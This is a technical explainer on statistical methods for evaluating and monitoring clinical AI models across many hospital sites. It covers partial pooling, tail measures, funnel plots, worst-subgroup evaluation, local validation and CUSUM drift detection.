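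HiBayES is a Bayesian method, so the analyst has to specify a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, before seeing the data. For the spread between subject areas, the example uses a prior that puts 95% of its weight on values below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart. Both areas have so much data that the prior hardly affects their estimates. However, two areas are too few to estimate the spread reliably, so a prediction for a third area would depend heavily on the prior.

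One rule that Luettgau and colleagues recommend would be risky for comparing sites. It treats two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies completely inside the wider one. In the earlier example, the site with 5 true cases had an interval from 69% to 88%. A large site at 80% would have an interval inside that range, so the two would count as equivalent, even though the small site has too few cases to support any conclusion. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference matters, and to call two sites equivalent only if the interval for their difference excludes anything larger.

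### Few sites and dissimilar sites

A multilevel model needs enough sites to estimate τ. Suppose an operator has ten hospitals with 50 true cases each, and their measured sensitivities have a variance of 57, which again gives an estimate of 5 points for τ. With only ten hospitals, the data are compatible with any τ from 0 to about 13 points. The adjusted estimate for a hospital that scored 60% could then be anything from 80%, if τ is zero, to 63%, if τ is 13 points. With 100 hospitals, the range for τ would be 3.5 to 6.7 points. In a more extreme example from the sepsis review, the prediction interval runs from 0.183 to 0.994 for the four studies that did not clearly report how far ahead the model predicted sepsis.

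Adding more cases or models from the same few places does not make up for having few independent sites. In *Machine learning models for adverse drug reaction prediction*, Cappello, Oster and colleagues (2026) combined 30 models from nine studies, using a three-level analysis because models from the same study resemble each other. When the 30 models were treated as independent, those that used data on the proteins a drug acts on seemed to do significantly worse (p = 0.0002). This result came mainly from one study, and it disappeared in a multilevel analysis (p = 0.75). Cappello and colleagues add that the three-level model does not compensate for the small number of independent studies. A portfolio may have a similar structure, for instance when 40 hospitals belong to five groups that each share records software and staff training. An analyst should then add a level for the group, but any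 estimate of how much groups differ will still rest on only five of them.

With few sites, the analyst can use knowledge from similar products to choose a prior for τ, then report the site estimates for several plausible values of τ. If a site looks acceptable with a τ of 3 points but unacceptable with a τ of 10, the data are insufficient to determine whether it is acceptable.

Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect some sites to do better than others. That is often false. The sepsis models did better in emergency departments than in intensive care, so it makes little sense to pull the estimate for an intensive care unit towards an average dominated by emergency departments. The usual remedy is to add site characteristics to the model:

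ln[p(s) / (1 − p(s))] = μ + β × x(s) + u(s),

where x(s) is a characteristic such as the share of patients in intensive care and β is its effect. The model then pulls each site towards the level expected for sites of its kind. Suppose small rural clinics average 68%, with a standard deviation of 4 points among them. A rural clinic that scores 60% on 50 cases then gets an estimate of 66% instead of 71%.

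This adjustment can also hide poor performance. If x(s) records whether a clinic has an old scanner, and a sensitivity of 66% is normal for clinics that do, u(s) will be close to zero for a clinic at 66%. An engineer can use u(s) to check whether anything besides the scanner is wrong. But the low sensitivity affects the clinic's patients whatever its cause, so the operator should judge the clinic by its full estimate, not by u(s) alone.

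### Broken sites and small sites

The normal distribution suits sites that differ for many small reasons, but not a portfolio in which the system works well at most sites and has broken down at a few, perhaps because of a faulty data connection. With an average of 80% and a τ of 5 points, about one site in 12,000 should score 60% or less on 500 cases. If an operator with 20 sites has such a site, the assumption of normality is probably wrong.

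Broken sites also distort the estimates for the others. Suppose 19 sites have an average sensitivity of 80% with a τ of 5 points, and the twentieth has a sensitivity of 55%. The overall average falls by about a point, but τ rises to about 7 points. The prediction interval becomes too wide for the working sites and still doesn't include the failed one.

One remedy is a distribution with heavier tails, which allows for occasional extreme sites. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 5 points is similar to the normal distribution near the centre, but it makes a true sensitivity far below the average less implausible. The site with an observed sensitivity of 60% on 50 cases therefore gets an estimate of 67% instead of 71%.

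A *mixture* model instead assumes two kinds of site. Suppose 95% of sites work normally, with an average of 80%, and 5% are broken, with an average of 55%, and τ is 5 points within each kind. For the same site, the model then gives a 57% chance that it is broken and an overall estimate of 63%. The chance is more useful than the estimate, which lies between the two kinds and describes neither well. Both depend on the assumed share of broken sites. If that share is 2%, the chance falls to 34%. An operator with 20 sites cannot estimate the share from the data and has to rely on experience with similar systems.

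Luettgau and colleagues found that most tasks in GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, had success rates of either 0 or 100%. They therefore used a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution. A beta distribution can have peaks at 0 and 100%, but it cannot have one peak at 55% and another at 80%, so a mixture model is the better choice when the system still works at some sites but much less well than elsewhere.

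Shrinkage is most dangerous for small sites that really have failed. If a site's true sensitivity is 60% and it has 50 true cases a year, its adjusted estimate will typically be about 71%. The adjustment reduces the average error over all sites but increases the error at the site that most needs attention. An operator who requires at least 70% everywhere and looks only at adjusted estimates would often pass this site. If the site's sensitivity stays the same, its estimate will approach 60% as cases accumulate, but collecting 500 cases will take ten years.

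Operators should therefore publish the raw and adjusted results side by side, as Luettgau and colleagues do in their charts, along with the number of cases. For this site the entry would be 30 of 50 cases flagged, a raw sensitivity of 60%, and an adjusted sensitivity of 71%, with an interval from 64% to 79%. It could also include the probability that the true sensitivity is below 70%, which is 37% under the normal distribution and 73% under the mixture with 5% broken sites. This probability depends heavily on which distribution is assumed, and 20 sites are too few to test that assumption, so it would be better to inspect the site or review more of its cases than to choose between the two models.

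## Reporting the worst sites as well as the average

An operator with hundreds of sites needs a short summary as well as a full list of results. The operator can report a *tail measure*, a figure that describes the worst sites, next to the average. The ten invented sites below each have 2,000 true cases, so chance has little effect on their results.

| Site | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
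|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 86% | 81% | 72% | 57% |

The average sensitivity is 84%. Before seeing the results, the operator set a *performance floor* of 75%, the lowest sensitivity it would accept at any site.

| Tail measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst site | 57% | How badly does the system do anywhere in this portfolio? |
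| Tenth percentile | 57% to 70.5% | What level do about nine in ten sites reach? |
| Share of sites below the floor | 20% | How many sites need action? |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 64.5% | How well does the system do at its weakest sites taken together? |

The tenth percentile is given as a range because software packages place it at different points between the lowest and second-lowest of the ten results. With 100 sites, they usually agree closely.

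In finance, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes is called *conditional value at risk*. The mean of the worst fifth is one example. The share need not be a whole number of sites. The worst 15% of ten sites is one and a half sites, so site J counts fully and site I counts half, which gives (57 + 0.5 × 72) / 1.5 = 62%.

The measures respond differently to the same change. If site J improved from 57% to 74%, the share below the floor would stay at 20%, because J would still be below it. The mean of the worst fifth would rise to 73%, and the worst-site figure to 72%, which is site I's result. All four measures count every site equally. An operator who cares more about patients than sites can average over the worst fifth of cases instead. In some portfolios, all of those cases come from one large site.

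### The lowest of many results

Most sites have far fewer than 2,000 true cases, which makes tail measures misleading. Suppose 100 sites each have 50 true cases and a true sensitivity of 80%. The lowest measured sensitivity will most likely be about 66%. With 10 such sites the lowest result is typically 72%, and with 1,000 it is 60%. The worst site of a vendor with many customers will therefore look worse than that of a vendor with few.

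The other tail measures have the same problem. Among the 100 identical sites, the tenth percentile and the mean of the worst fifth would both be about 72%. About 19 sites would appear to fall below a floor of 75%.

### Funnel plots

A *funnel plot* shows which results chance could explain. Each site is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its result on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the average or a target *t*, and curves on either side mark the limits

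t ± k × s,

where *s* is the standard error of a site that exactly meets the target. With *k* at about 2, 95% of such sites lie between the limits, and with *k* at about 3, 99.8% do. The limits are wide for small sites and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its shape. The table shows the lower limits for a target of 80%.

| True cases at the site | 95% limit | 99.8% limit | 95% limit if true results also vary (τ = 5 points) |
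|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| 50 | 69% | 63% | 65% |
| 200 | 74% | 71% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 76% | 70% |

A site that scores 66% on 50 cases is outside the 95% limit but inside the 99.8% limit. That is unremarkable among 100 sites, since about five would fall outside the 95% limits by chance.

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's healthcare regulator used these plots. One shows how rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, changed from one year to the next at 168 hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts were outside the 95% limits, but chance alone would have put 8.4 there, so about half may have been false alarms. Three were outside the 99.8% limits, where chance would have put fewer than one.

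An operator can limit such mistakes by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged sites that are false alarms. The usual procedure is to calculate a p-value for each site and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Here, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as low as the site's if its true sensitivity were 80%. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% among 100 sites, the operator sets a limit of 0.001 for the smallest p-value, 0.002 for the second, and so on up to 0.1 for the largest. The operator then finds the last site in the list whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that site and every site before it.

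In the example, the procedure does not flag a lone site with 66%, which has a p-value of 0.014, but it does flag a lone site with 60%, which has a p-value of 0.0009. If ten sites scored 64%, the procedure would flag all of them, because their p-value of 0.006 is below the tenth limit of 0.01. Chance would rarely produce so many results that low. When Spiegelhalter's team used this method on a very large number of hospital indicators, the cut-off was usually near 0.001. The regulator adopted 0.001 as a fixed rule because a cut-off that changes with the data is hard to explain.

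The limits for large sites need a further correction. With 1,000 cases, a site at 77% is outside the 95% limits, even though a three-point gap may only reflect slightly older patients. The last column of the table therefore adds the between-site variance, τ², so the limits become t ± k × √(s² + τ²) and the lower one levels off at about 70%. Because a few failed sites can inflate τ and so widen the limits, Spiegelhalter and colleagues pull the most extreme results, such as the top and bottom tenth, in toward the rest before estimating the variance.

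Some evidence suggests that flags of this general kind find real problems. In 2006, the regulator inspected trusts that its data had flagged as risky, along with a random sample of the others. Inspectors rejected 26% of the flagged trusts' claims to meet a standard, compared with 13% in the random sample. The unflagged trusts therefore had plenty of problems too.

### The probability that a site is below the floor

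A funnel plot with the wider limits identifies unusual sites, which are not always the unacceptable ones. A site with a measured sensitivity of 72% on 1,000 cases is inside those limits, yet its true sensitivity is almost certainly below a floor of 75%. Checking sites against a performance floor means looking for what Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, call *extremes*, which may fit the normal spread between sites but lie beyond some threshold. They distinguish these from *outliers*, which do not fit that spread.

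A multilevel model gives the probability that a site's true value is below the floor:

probability = Φ[(floor − estimate for site *s*) / √(w(s) × v(s))].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the estimate is partially pooled, v(s) is the chance variance and w(s) is the weight on the site's own result. The table shows this calculation for three sites with a floor of 70%, an average of 80% and a τ of 5 points.

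| Measured sensitivity | True cases | Adjusted estimate | Probability of being below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 77% | 7% |
| 60% | 50 | 71% | 37% |
| 68% | 500 | 69% | 65% |

Of the three sites, the one with the best measured result is the most likely to be below the floor, because only it has enough cases to rule out bad luck. Ranking the sites by raw results would put them in the opposite order.

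The operator still has to decide how high the probability must be before it acts. *Classification Loss Function for Parameter Ensembles in Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Ginestet, Best and Richardson, 2011) derives the best rule from the relative severity of the two possible mistakes. If overlooking a failing site is four times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, the operator should inspect whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. It would then inspect the second and third sites, although the second site's adjusted estimate is above the floor. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the operator would inspect only the third site.

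Jones and Spiegelhalter object to a common variant that uses the average instead of a floor. If the average is 80%, a site that scores 78% on 5,000 cases has a more than 99.9% probability of being below it. But the site is only two points below average, so a visit would waste an inspector's time.

### How many sites are below the floor

The share of sites below the floor is hard to estimate because raw results exaggerate the differences between sites and adjusted estimates understate them. With 50 cases per site, an average of 80% and a τ of 5 points, 23 of 1,000 sites would truly be below 70%, but raw results would put 93 sites below that level and adjusted estimates would put 1 there.

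*Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) proposed estimates that should be reasonably accurate for each site, rank the sites well and have the right spread.

1. For every level *t*, calculate each site's probability of being below *t* and average these probabilities over all *k* sites. The result, G(t), estimates the share of sites below *t*.
2. Calculate each site's expected rank, given the uncertainty about all the sites, and sort the sites by it.
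3. Give the site in position *j* the value at which G reaches (2j − 1)/(2k). With 100 sites, the lowest gets the value at 0.5%, the next the value at 1.5%, and so on.

The first step alone is enough to estimate the share of sites below a floor. The other two give each site a value consistent with that share, so that a chart of the sites has a realistic spread.

| | Raw results | Adjusted estimates | Triple-goal estimates | True values |
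|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between sites | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share of sites below 70% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Typical lowest value among 100 sites | 61% | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| Average squared error per site | 32 | 14 | 17 | |

In the last row, a site with a measured sensitivity of 60% has an adjusted estimate of 71% and a triple-goal estimate of about 67%. The triple-goal estimates capture the spread across sites better, but the adjusted estimates are closer to the truth on average over all sites. An operator should therefore use the adjusted estimates for decisions about a single site and the triple-goal estimates to describe the portfolio.

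Simulations support using different estimates for different purposes. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) compared the methods in 702 simulated settings with 25 to 100 sites. The ordinary adjusted estimates were the most accurate for individual sites in all 702 settings. Triple-goal estimates described the distribution of sites better than the adjusted ones in 688. They can also rank the sites better than raw results do when some sites have much more data than others. If all sites have equally precise results, the raw and adjusted figures rank them in the same order.

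Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) agree in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that no single set of estimates can be best for all three purposes. They argue that publishing one set that does well on all three makes results easier to communicate and more credible. But operators can easily publish several sets, since free software such as Lockwood's *triple_goal* returns the adjusted and triple-goal estimates side by side.

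*Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) describes the method as not robust because it depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true values. This is a serious limitation for portfolios with a few broken sites, so an operator should check whether the estimated share below the floor changes much under a distribution with heavier tails.

Sometimes the data contain too little information about the sites for any of these methods to help. Lee re-analysed an American trial of online summer courses for students who had failed a class, treating each combination of school and subject as a site. The 32 sites had a median of 49 student records. Lee's index runs from 0, when differences between sites are all chance, to 1, when they are all real. The index was 0.67 (interval 0.50 to 0.81) for whether students passed the course and 0.32 (interval 0.02 to 0.60) for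 credits earned by the fourth year. The trial therefore gave fairly good information about how sites differed in pass rates, but perhaps almost none about how they differed in credits earned.

### Weak groups that nobody has labelled

These measures need a list of sites, so they cannot find a failure that affects, say, elderly patients on night shifts at every hospital. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) extends conditional value at risk to groups without labels. The analyst chooses a set of attributes, such as age, time of day and type of scanner, and the minimum share of cases, α, that a group must contain. The method then estimates the highest average loss in any group of at least that size that these attributes can define. The loss can be the error rate or another measure of how wrong the predictions are.

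No record shows the expected loss for a particular kind of patient, so the analyst has to estimate it:

1. Divide the cases into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other parts to train a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the chosen attributes.
3. In the part set aside, select the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss.
4. Calculate the average loss for this group, using the actual losses to correct errors in the predicted ones.
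5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn and average the results.

The loss is measured on cases that weren't used to train the second model, which avoids most of the bias that produced the 66% in the earlier example. But if the second model fails to find the worst group of a given size, the measured loss will usually understate that group's loss. A low measured loss may only mean that the attributes didn't include the one that mattered.

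The analyst can also set a highest acceptable error rate and work out how small a group can be before it might exceed that rate. Suppose a system has an error rate of 40% for a tenth of cases and 5% for the rest, or 8.5% overall. The worst fifth of cases has an error rate of 22.5%, and the worst half has 12%. If the highest acceptable rate is 15%, every group with more than 35% of the cases is acceptable, but some smaller groups are not.

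The choice of attributes determines how strict the test is. If the attributes include everything about a case, even whether the system got it right, the worst tenth of cases for any system with a 10% error rate will all be errors, so the test can't distinguish between such systems.

Li and colleagues applied the method to four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. In the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as the three more complex ones for groups of every size, which is a good reason to prefer it.

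Their second test is about choosing between models with similar averages. Four models classified satellite images by land use. The first two columns of results are for images from the same years as the training data. *Loss* is a penalty that also reflects how confident a wrong answer was, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Accuracy, 2016 to 2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016 to 2018 |
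|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |

A developer who chose by average loss would have taken DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest accuracy on the later images. Choosing by worst-group loss, calculated only from the earlier images, would have led them to CLIP WiSE-FT, which did best on the later ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and four models, and Li and colleagues included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found it robust.

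The worst result among many groups can be unreliable, especially when the group is small. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict death across 158 groups of intensive care patients to find where their performance differed most. Each group's score combined the gap between the models' AUROCs with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but there were too few of them for a reliable conclusion. The only clear finding based on enough patients was for heart patients of all ages, who scored 0.193. An audit that reported only the worst group would have highlighted one of the least certain results. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe small groups as "both hard to estimate and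 easy to discover by chance".

The same caution applies to *federated learning*, in which hospitals, phones or other participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. Researchers often report the average accuracy of the worst tenth of participants alongside the overall average. This is conditional value at risk with participants in place of sites. If a model were 80% accurate for every participant and each had 50 test cases, the worst tenth would average about 70% by chance alone. The measure is more useful for comparing two models on the same test cases, since chance lowers both figures by a similar amount.

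### When the average is the better guide

A tail measure can rank the wrong system higher even when it has no chance error. Suppose an operator with 20 equally large sites can choose between two systems. System A is 95% accurate at 19 sites and 50% accurate at the other. System B is 85% accurate at all 20.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 92.75% | 85% |
| Errors in 20,000 cases | 1,450 | 3,000 |
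| Worst site | 50% | 85% |
| Mean of the worst tenth of sites | 72.5% | 85% |
| Mean of the worst quarter of sites | 86% | 85% |
| Share of sites below a floor of 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of sites below a floor of 90% | 5% | 100% |

System A makes fewer than half as many errors overall as System B. B is better at the worst site and across the worst tenth of sites, but A is slightly better across the worst quarter. Moving the floor from 80% to 90% also reverses the choice. An operator should therefore set the floor and the size of the tail before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever definition supports the system it already prefers.

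The average is a reasonable basis for the choice if an error does about the same harm wherever it occurs and gains at one site can make up for losses at another. This is true of a retailer whose forecasts lead to unsold stock, because all the losses come out of one budget. The average is also much more precise than the result for a single site. With 50 cases at each of 20 sites and an accuracy of 80%, its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 5.7 for one site.

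B is easier to defend when the people at the weak site have no alternative and the harm is serious, as with missed cancers. With 1,000 cases per site, A makes 350 more errors than B at the weak site and 1,900 fewer at the others, so B is better only if an error at the weak site counts at least 5.4 times as much as one elsewhere. Some people would accept that ratio for a site that serves patients who already get poor care, but few would accept it just because the site has an unusual scanner.

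B also protects against changes in the operator's mix of sites. If the weak site, or others like it, came to handle more than 22% of the cases, A would make more errors in total than B. This matters to a vendor expanding into places unlike its current ones.

Li and colleagues connect the worst-case approach with the philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, under which the best arrangement is the one where the worst-off group does best. Applying the principle strictly to the worst site would mean choosing a system that is 51% accurate everywhere over system A, a choice hardly any patient would want. One compromise is to choose the system with the best average among those that meet a minimum accuracy at every site. Another, which Li and colleagues include in their general framework, is to score systems by a weighted mean of the average and the tail. If the tail is the worst tenth of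 sites, B scores higher than A once the tail gets more than 38% of the weight.

Worst-case comparisons also assume that all sites could reach similar results. The sepsis models did worse in intensive care than in emergency departments, largely because patients with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart in intensive care. A unit with such patients could have the lowest score under every available system and still benefit from using one, if its doctors would do worse without it. The minimum acceptable score for that unit should depend on how well its doctors would do without the system.

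An operator can often use different systems at different sites. Using A at the 19 good sites and B at the weak one would cause 1,100 errors, fewer than either system alone. The operator can do this only if it knows which site is weak, so it needs results for each site even if it judges the portfolio by the average.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can also try to raise the lowest results during training. Standard training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a group with 2% of the cases has little influence. *Distributionally robust optimisation* instead minimises the largest average loss among a set of groups:

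choose the model that minimises max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*).

The training procedure gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Simpler alternatives are to train a separate model for each group, sample all groups equally, or train normally and choose the version that does best in its worst group.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested all of these on hospital records from three databases. The models predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions, and patients were grouped by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, no method did better than standard training on all the data, either for the worst group or overall.

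Their results for predicting deaths in a database of 212,140 patients are typical. The standard model had an overall AUROC of 0.827, but this ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. Choosing the version with the best worst-group AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 without improving the worst group. Equal sampling improved calibration for Black patients. Robust optimisation across age groups generally made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. The simpler alternatives typically did better than robust optimisation and were easier to tune.

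One likely reason is that if the available records contain little information about which patients in a group will die, giving those records more weight cannot add it. Extra weight on a small group can also make a model fit chance patterns in its few records. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a group may require more data or less noisy data.

Later results suggest that the remedy works better when it addresses a known cause. Sampling both countries equally improved Tsue and colleagues' mammography model in each country. Singh and colleagues' insurance model improved more when it was updated for the affected group than when it was fully retrained.

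General-purpose robust training did less well in the satellite test. DenseNet IRM and DenseNet ERM are the same type of network, but IRM's training added a penalty meant to make the model rely on patterns that hold in every domain, or predefined part of the training data. On later African images, IRM was 31% accurate, while ERM, which used standard training, was 33% accurate. CLIP WiSE-FT, which was first trained on 400 million image-text pairs, reached 38%. This fits Pfohl and colleagues' conclusion about data, although the models also differed in other ways, and even the best one got most of the African images wrong.

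## Checking and monitoring performance at each site

Comparing sites requires results from each one, and most of these come from *local validation*, in which a site tests the system on its own cases before or during use. A site usually starts with stored records, then chooses a threshold, runs a silent trial on current patients and monitors the system for as long as it is in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends local validation whenever a hospital's patients, equipment or workflow differ materially from the developer's. It also advises hospitals to decide in advance which failures are unacceptable.

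### How many cases a site needs

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 1,000 past encounters and 3.3% of them involved sepsis. That gives it 33 true cases. If the model flags 20 of them, the measured sensitivity is about 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 33) = 0.17.

The true sensitivity could therefore be from about 43% to 77%. Solving the same formula for the number of cases gives the number a hospital needs for a smaller margin. The last column uses the prevalence at MetroHealth, which was the lowest among the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study.

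| Margin of error | True cases needed | Encounters at 3.3% prevalence | Encounters at 1.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 33 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 10 points | 92 | 2,800 | 5,100 |
| 5 points | 369 | 11,200 | 20,500 |
| 3 points | 1,024 | 31,000 | 56,900 |

The 1,000 encounters give a much better estimate of specificity, because 967 of the patients did not have sepsis. If specificity is 90%, the margin of error is less than 2 percentage points. Even a small hospital can therefore learn fairly quickly how many false alerts its nurses would face, though it may need years to measure sensitivity well.

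A test with 33 cases can still catch a serious failure. Suppose the hospital rejects any model that flags fewer than half of them. By chance, a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail about one time in eight, and one with a true sensitivity of 40% would pass equally often. The test can also reveal bad calibration. If the predicted risks add up to 66 cases and only 33 occur, the ratio of actual to predicted cases is 0.5, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.70, so chance is very unlikely to explain the overprediction.

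### Choosing a local threshold

A hospital can set its threshold to reach a target sensitivity. With 33 true cases and a target of 60%, it would use the 20th-highest score among those cases. Sensitivity measured on the same cases would then be about 60% even if the model worked poorly. On new patients, sensitivity at that threshold could be from about 42% to 75%.

The hospital can instead set the threshold based on the number of alerts its staff can handle. If they can handle alerts for 12% of patients, 1,000 encounters are enough to set a threshold that brings the alert rate to within about 2 percentage points of that target. This method suits small hospitals better, but they still need some evidence about sensitivity, because a model that ranked patients at random would also produce alerts for 12% of them.

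The vendor's default threshold is a poor substitute for either method, because the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed very different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity. If hospitals in a group choose their own thresholds, the group should publish them with the results, since one hospital may catch more sepsis than another only because it accepts more false alerts.

### The silent trial

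In a *silent trial*, the system scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This exposes problems that stored records can hide. For example, a stored record contains a patient's blood count even if the result arrived too late for the first score. In another example, Google's mammography system needed a new threshold for current cases.

A silent trial also avoids verification bias, because staff don't see the alerts. It may give the hospital its last estimate of sensitivity without this bias.

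A silent trial at a hospital with 33 sepsis cases a month needs about three months to reach a margin of error of 10 percentage points. At a hospital with 33 cases a year, it needs almost three years, and if the system works, patients there would go without useful alerts during that time. Even a long silent trial doesn't replace monitoring, because it can't show how staff will respond to alerts.

### Detecting a drop over time

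With 33 true cases a month, chance typically moves a hospital's measured sensitivity 8.5 points from its true value, so a lasting drop is hard to recognise from any single month. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up the evidence from case to case.

The analyst first chooses an acceptable sensitivity, say 60%, and an unacceptable one, say 40%. After each true case, the chart moves by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result at the unacceptable sensitivity divided by its probability at the acceptable one.

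- missed case: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = +0.405
- flagged case: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.405

Because the two steps are the same size here, the analyst can add 1 for a missed case and subtract 1 for a flagged one. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot delay a later alarm. If the first five cases are missed, missed, flagged, missed and missed, the total goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. At a sensitivity of 60%, the steps average −0.2 and the total stays near zero. At 40%, the steps average +0.2, so the total climbs until it reaches a limit and triggers an alarm.

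A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real drop. The table shows the averages for this chart, assuming 33 true cases a month at each site.

| Alarm limit | Cases between false alarms at one site | False alarms a year across 100 sites | Cases until an alarm after a drop to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 50 | 40 |
| 15 | 6,500 | 6 | 65 |
| 21 | 74,700 | 0.5 | 95 |

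With a limit of 10, one hospital gets a false alarm about every two years, which is manageable. A group of 100 hospitals gets about one a week, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the limit to 21 reduces false alarms across the whole group to one every two years, while the average delay in detecting a real drop in performance rises only from 40 cases to 95.

That delay is about three months at a hospital with 33 cases a month, but almost three years at one with 33 cases a year. Smaller drops also take longer to detect. If sensitivity falls to 50% instead of 40%, detection takes 110 cases on average, even with a limit of 10.

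Calculating a CUSUM for sensitivity also requires knowing which patients had the condition, and staff may find fewer of the missed cases once they rely on alerts. For systems that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate among all the X-rays reported this way is probably below 1%.

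Some problems show up before any outcomes are available. A hospital with 250 encounters a week and alerts for 12% of patients expects about 30 alerts, and chance typically shifts that number by 5. If a broken data connection halves the alerts to 15, the drop stands out in the first week. Counts of missing inputs and unscored patients can reveal problems just as early. These checks work at small sites too, but they can't detect a model that produces the usual number of alerts for the wrong patients.

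### When to stop or retrain

Monitoring helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to specific corrections and to people responsible for making them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that earlier reviews repeatedly recommended explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a system.

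The criteria can use the probability that a site's true sensitivity is below the floor. An operator might inspect a site when that probability passes 20% and suspend the system there when it passes 80%. The suspension threshold is higher because suspension also stops alerts for patients whose condition the system would have detected. An operator whose staff have a good alternative to the system could choose a lower suspension threshold.

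An inspection should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as a data fault, a new scanner or a software update. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, on prostate biopsies, proposes recording the model version and scanner conditions. It lists worse results after a change of scanner, staining or model as a possible trigger for action. If inspectors find no fault, they can check whether the patients have changed and whether a new threshold or recalibration would be enough.

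Retraining is harder at one site. A hospital with 33 sepsis cases a year has far too few to train a new model, and alerts may have distorted its data. If staff treat a flagged patient early and sepsis never develops, the useful alert looks false in the record. A model retrained on such records could learn not to flag similar patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining decisions.

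A retrained model also needs a new local validation and a new chart, since the old model's results don't apply to it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals formally approve each update and be able to return to the previous version. In a large hospital group, updating a few sites first limits the damage from a bad version.

### What hospitals do

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they test them. A 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. So only about 40% of all hospitals both used predictive models and had tested their accuracy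 on local data.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share testing them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after introducing them.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals know their own results. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked about tests on data from the "hospital or health system". If a group of 40 hospitals ran one test on their combined data, all 40 could truthfully answer yes, even if nobody had looked at any single hospital's results.

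UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a smaller survey that the Pittsburgh health system produced with the research firm KLAS, found that 92% of organisations evaluate AI from outside vendors before using it, with methods ranging from formal tests to limited pilots. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, only 11 of the 25 executives surveyed said their organisation had somewhere to test such products. Some said that local testing is difficult when the AI is part of a vendor's larger platform. With so few respondents, the true share of organisations with a test environment could be anywhere from about 25% to 64%.

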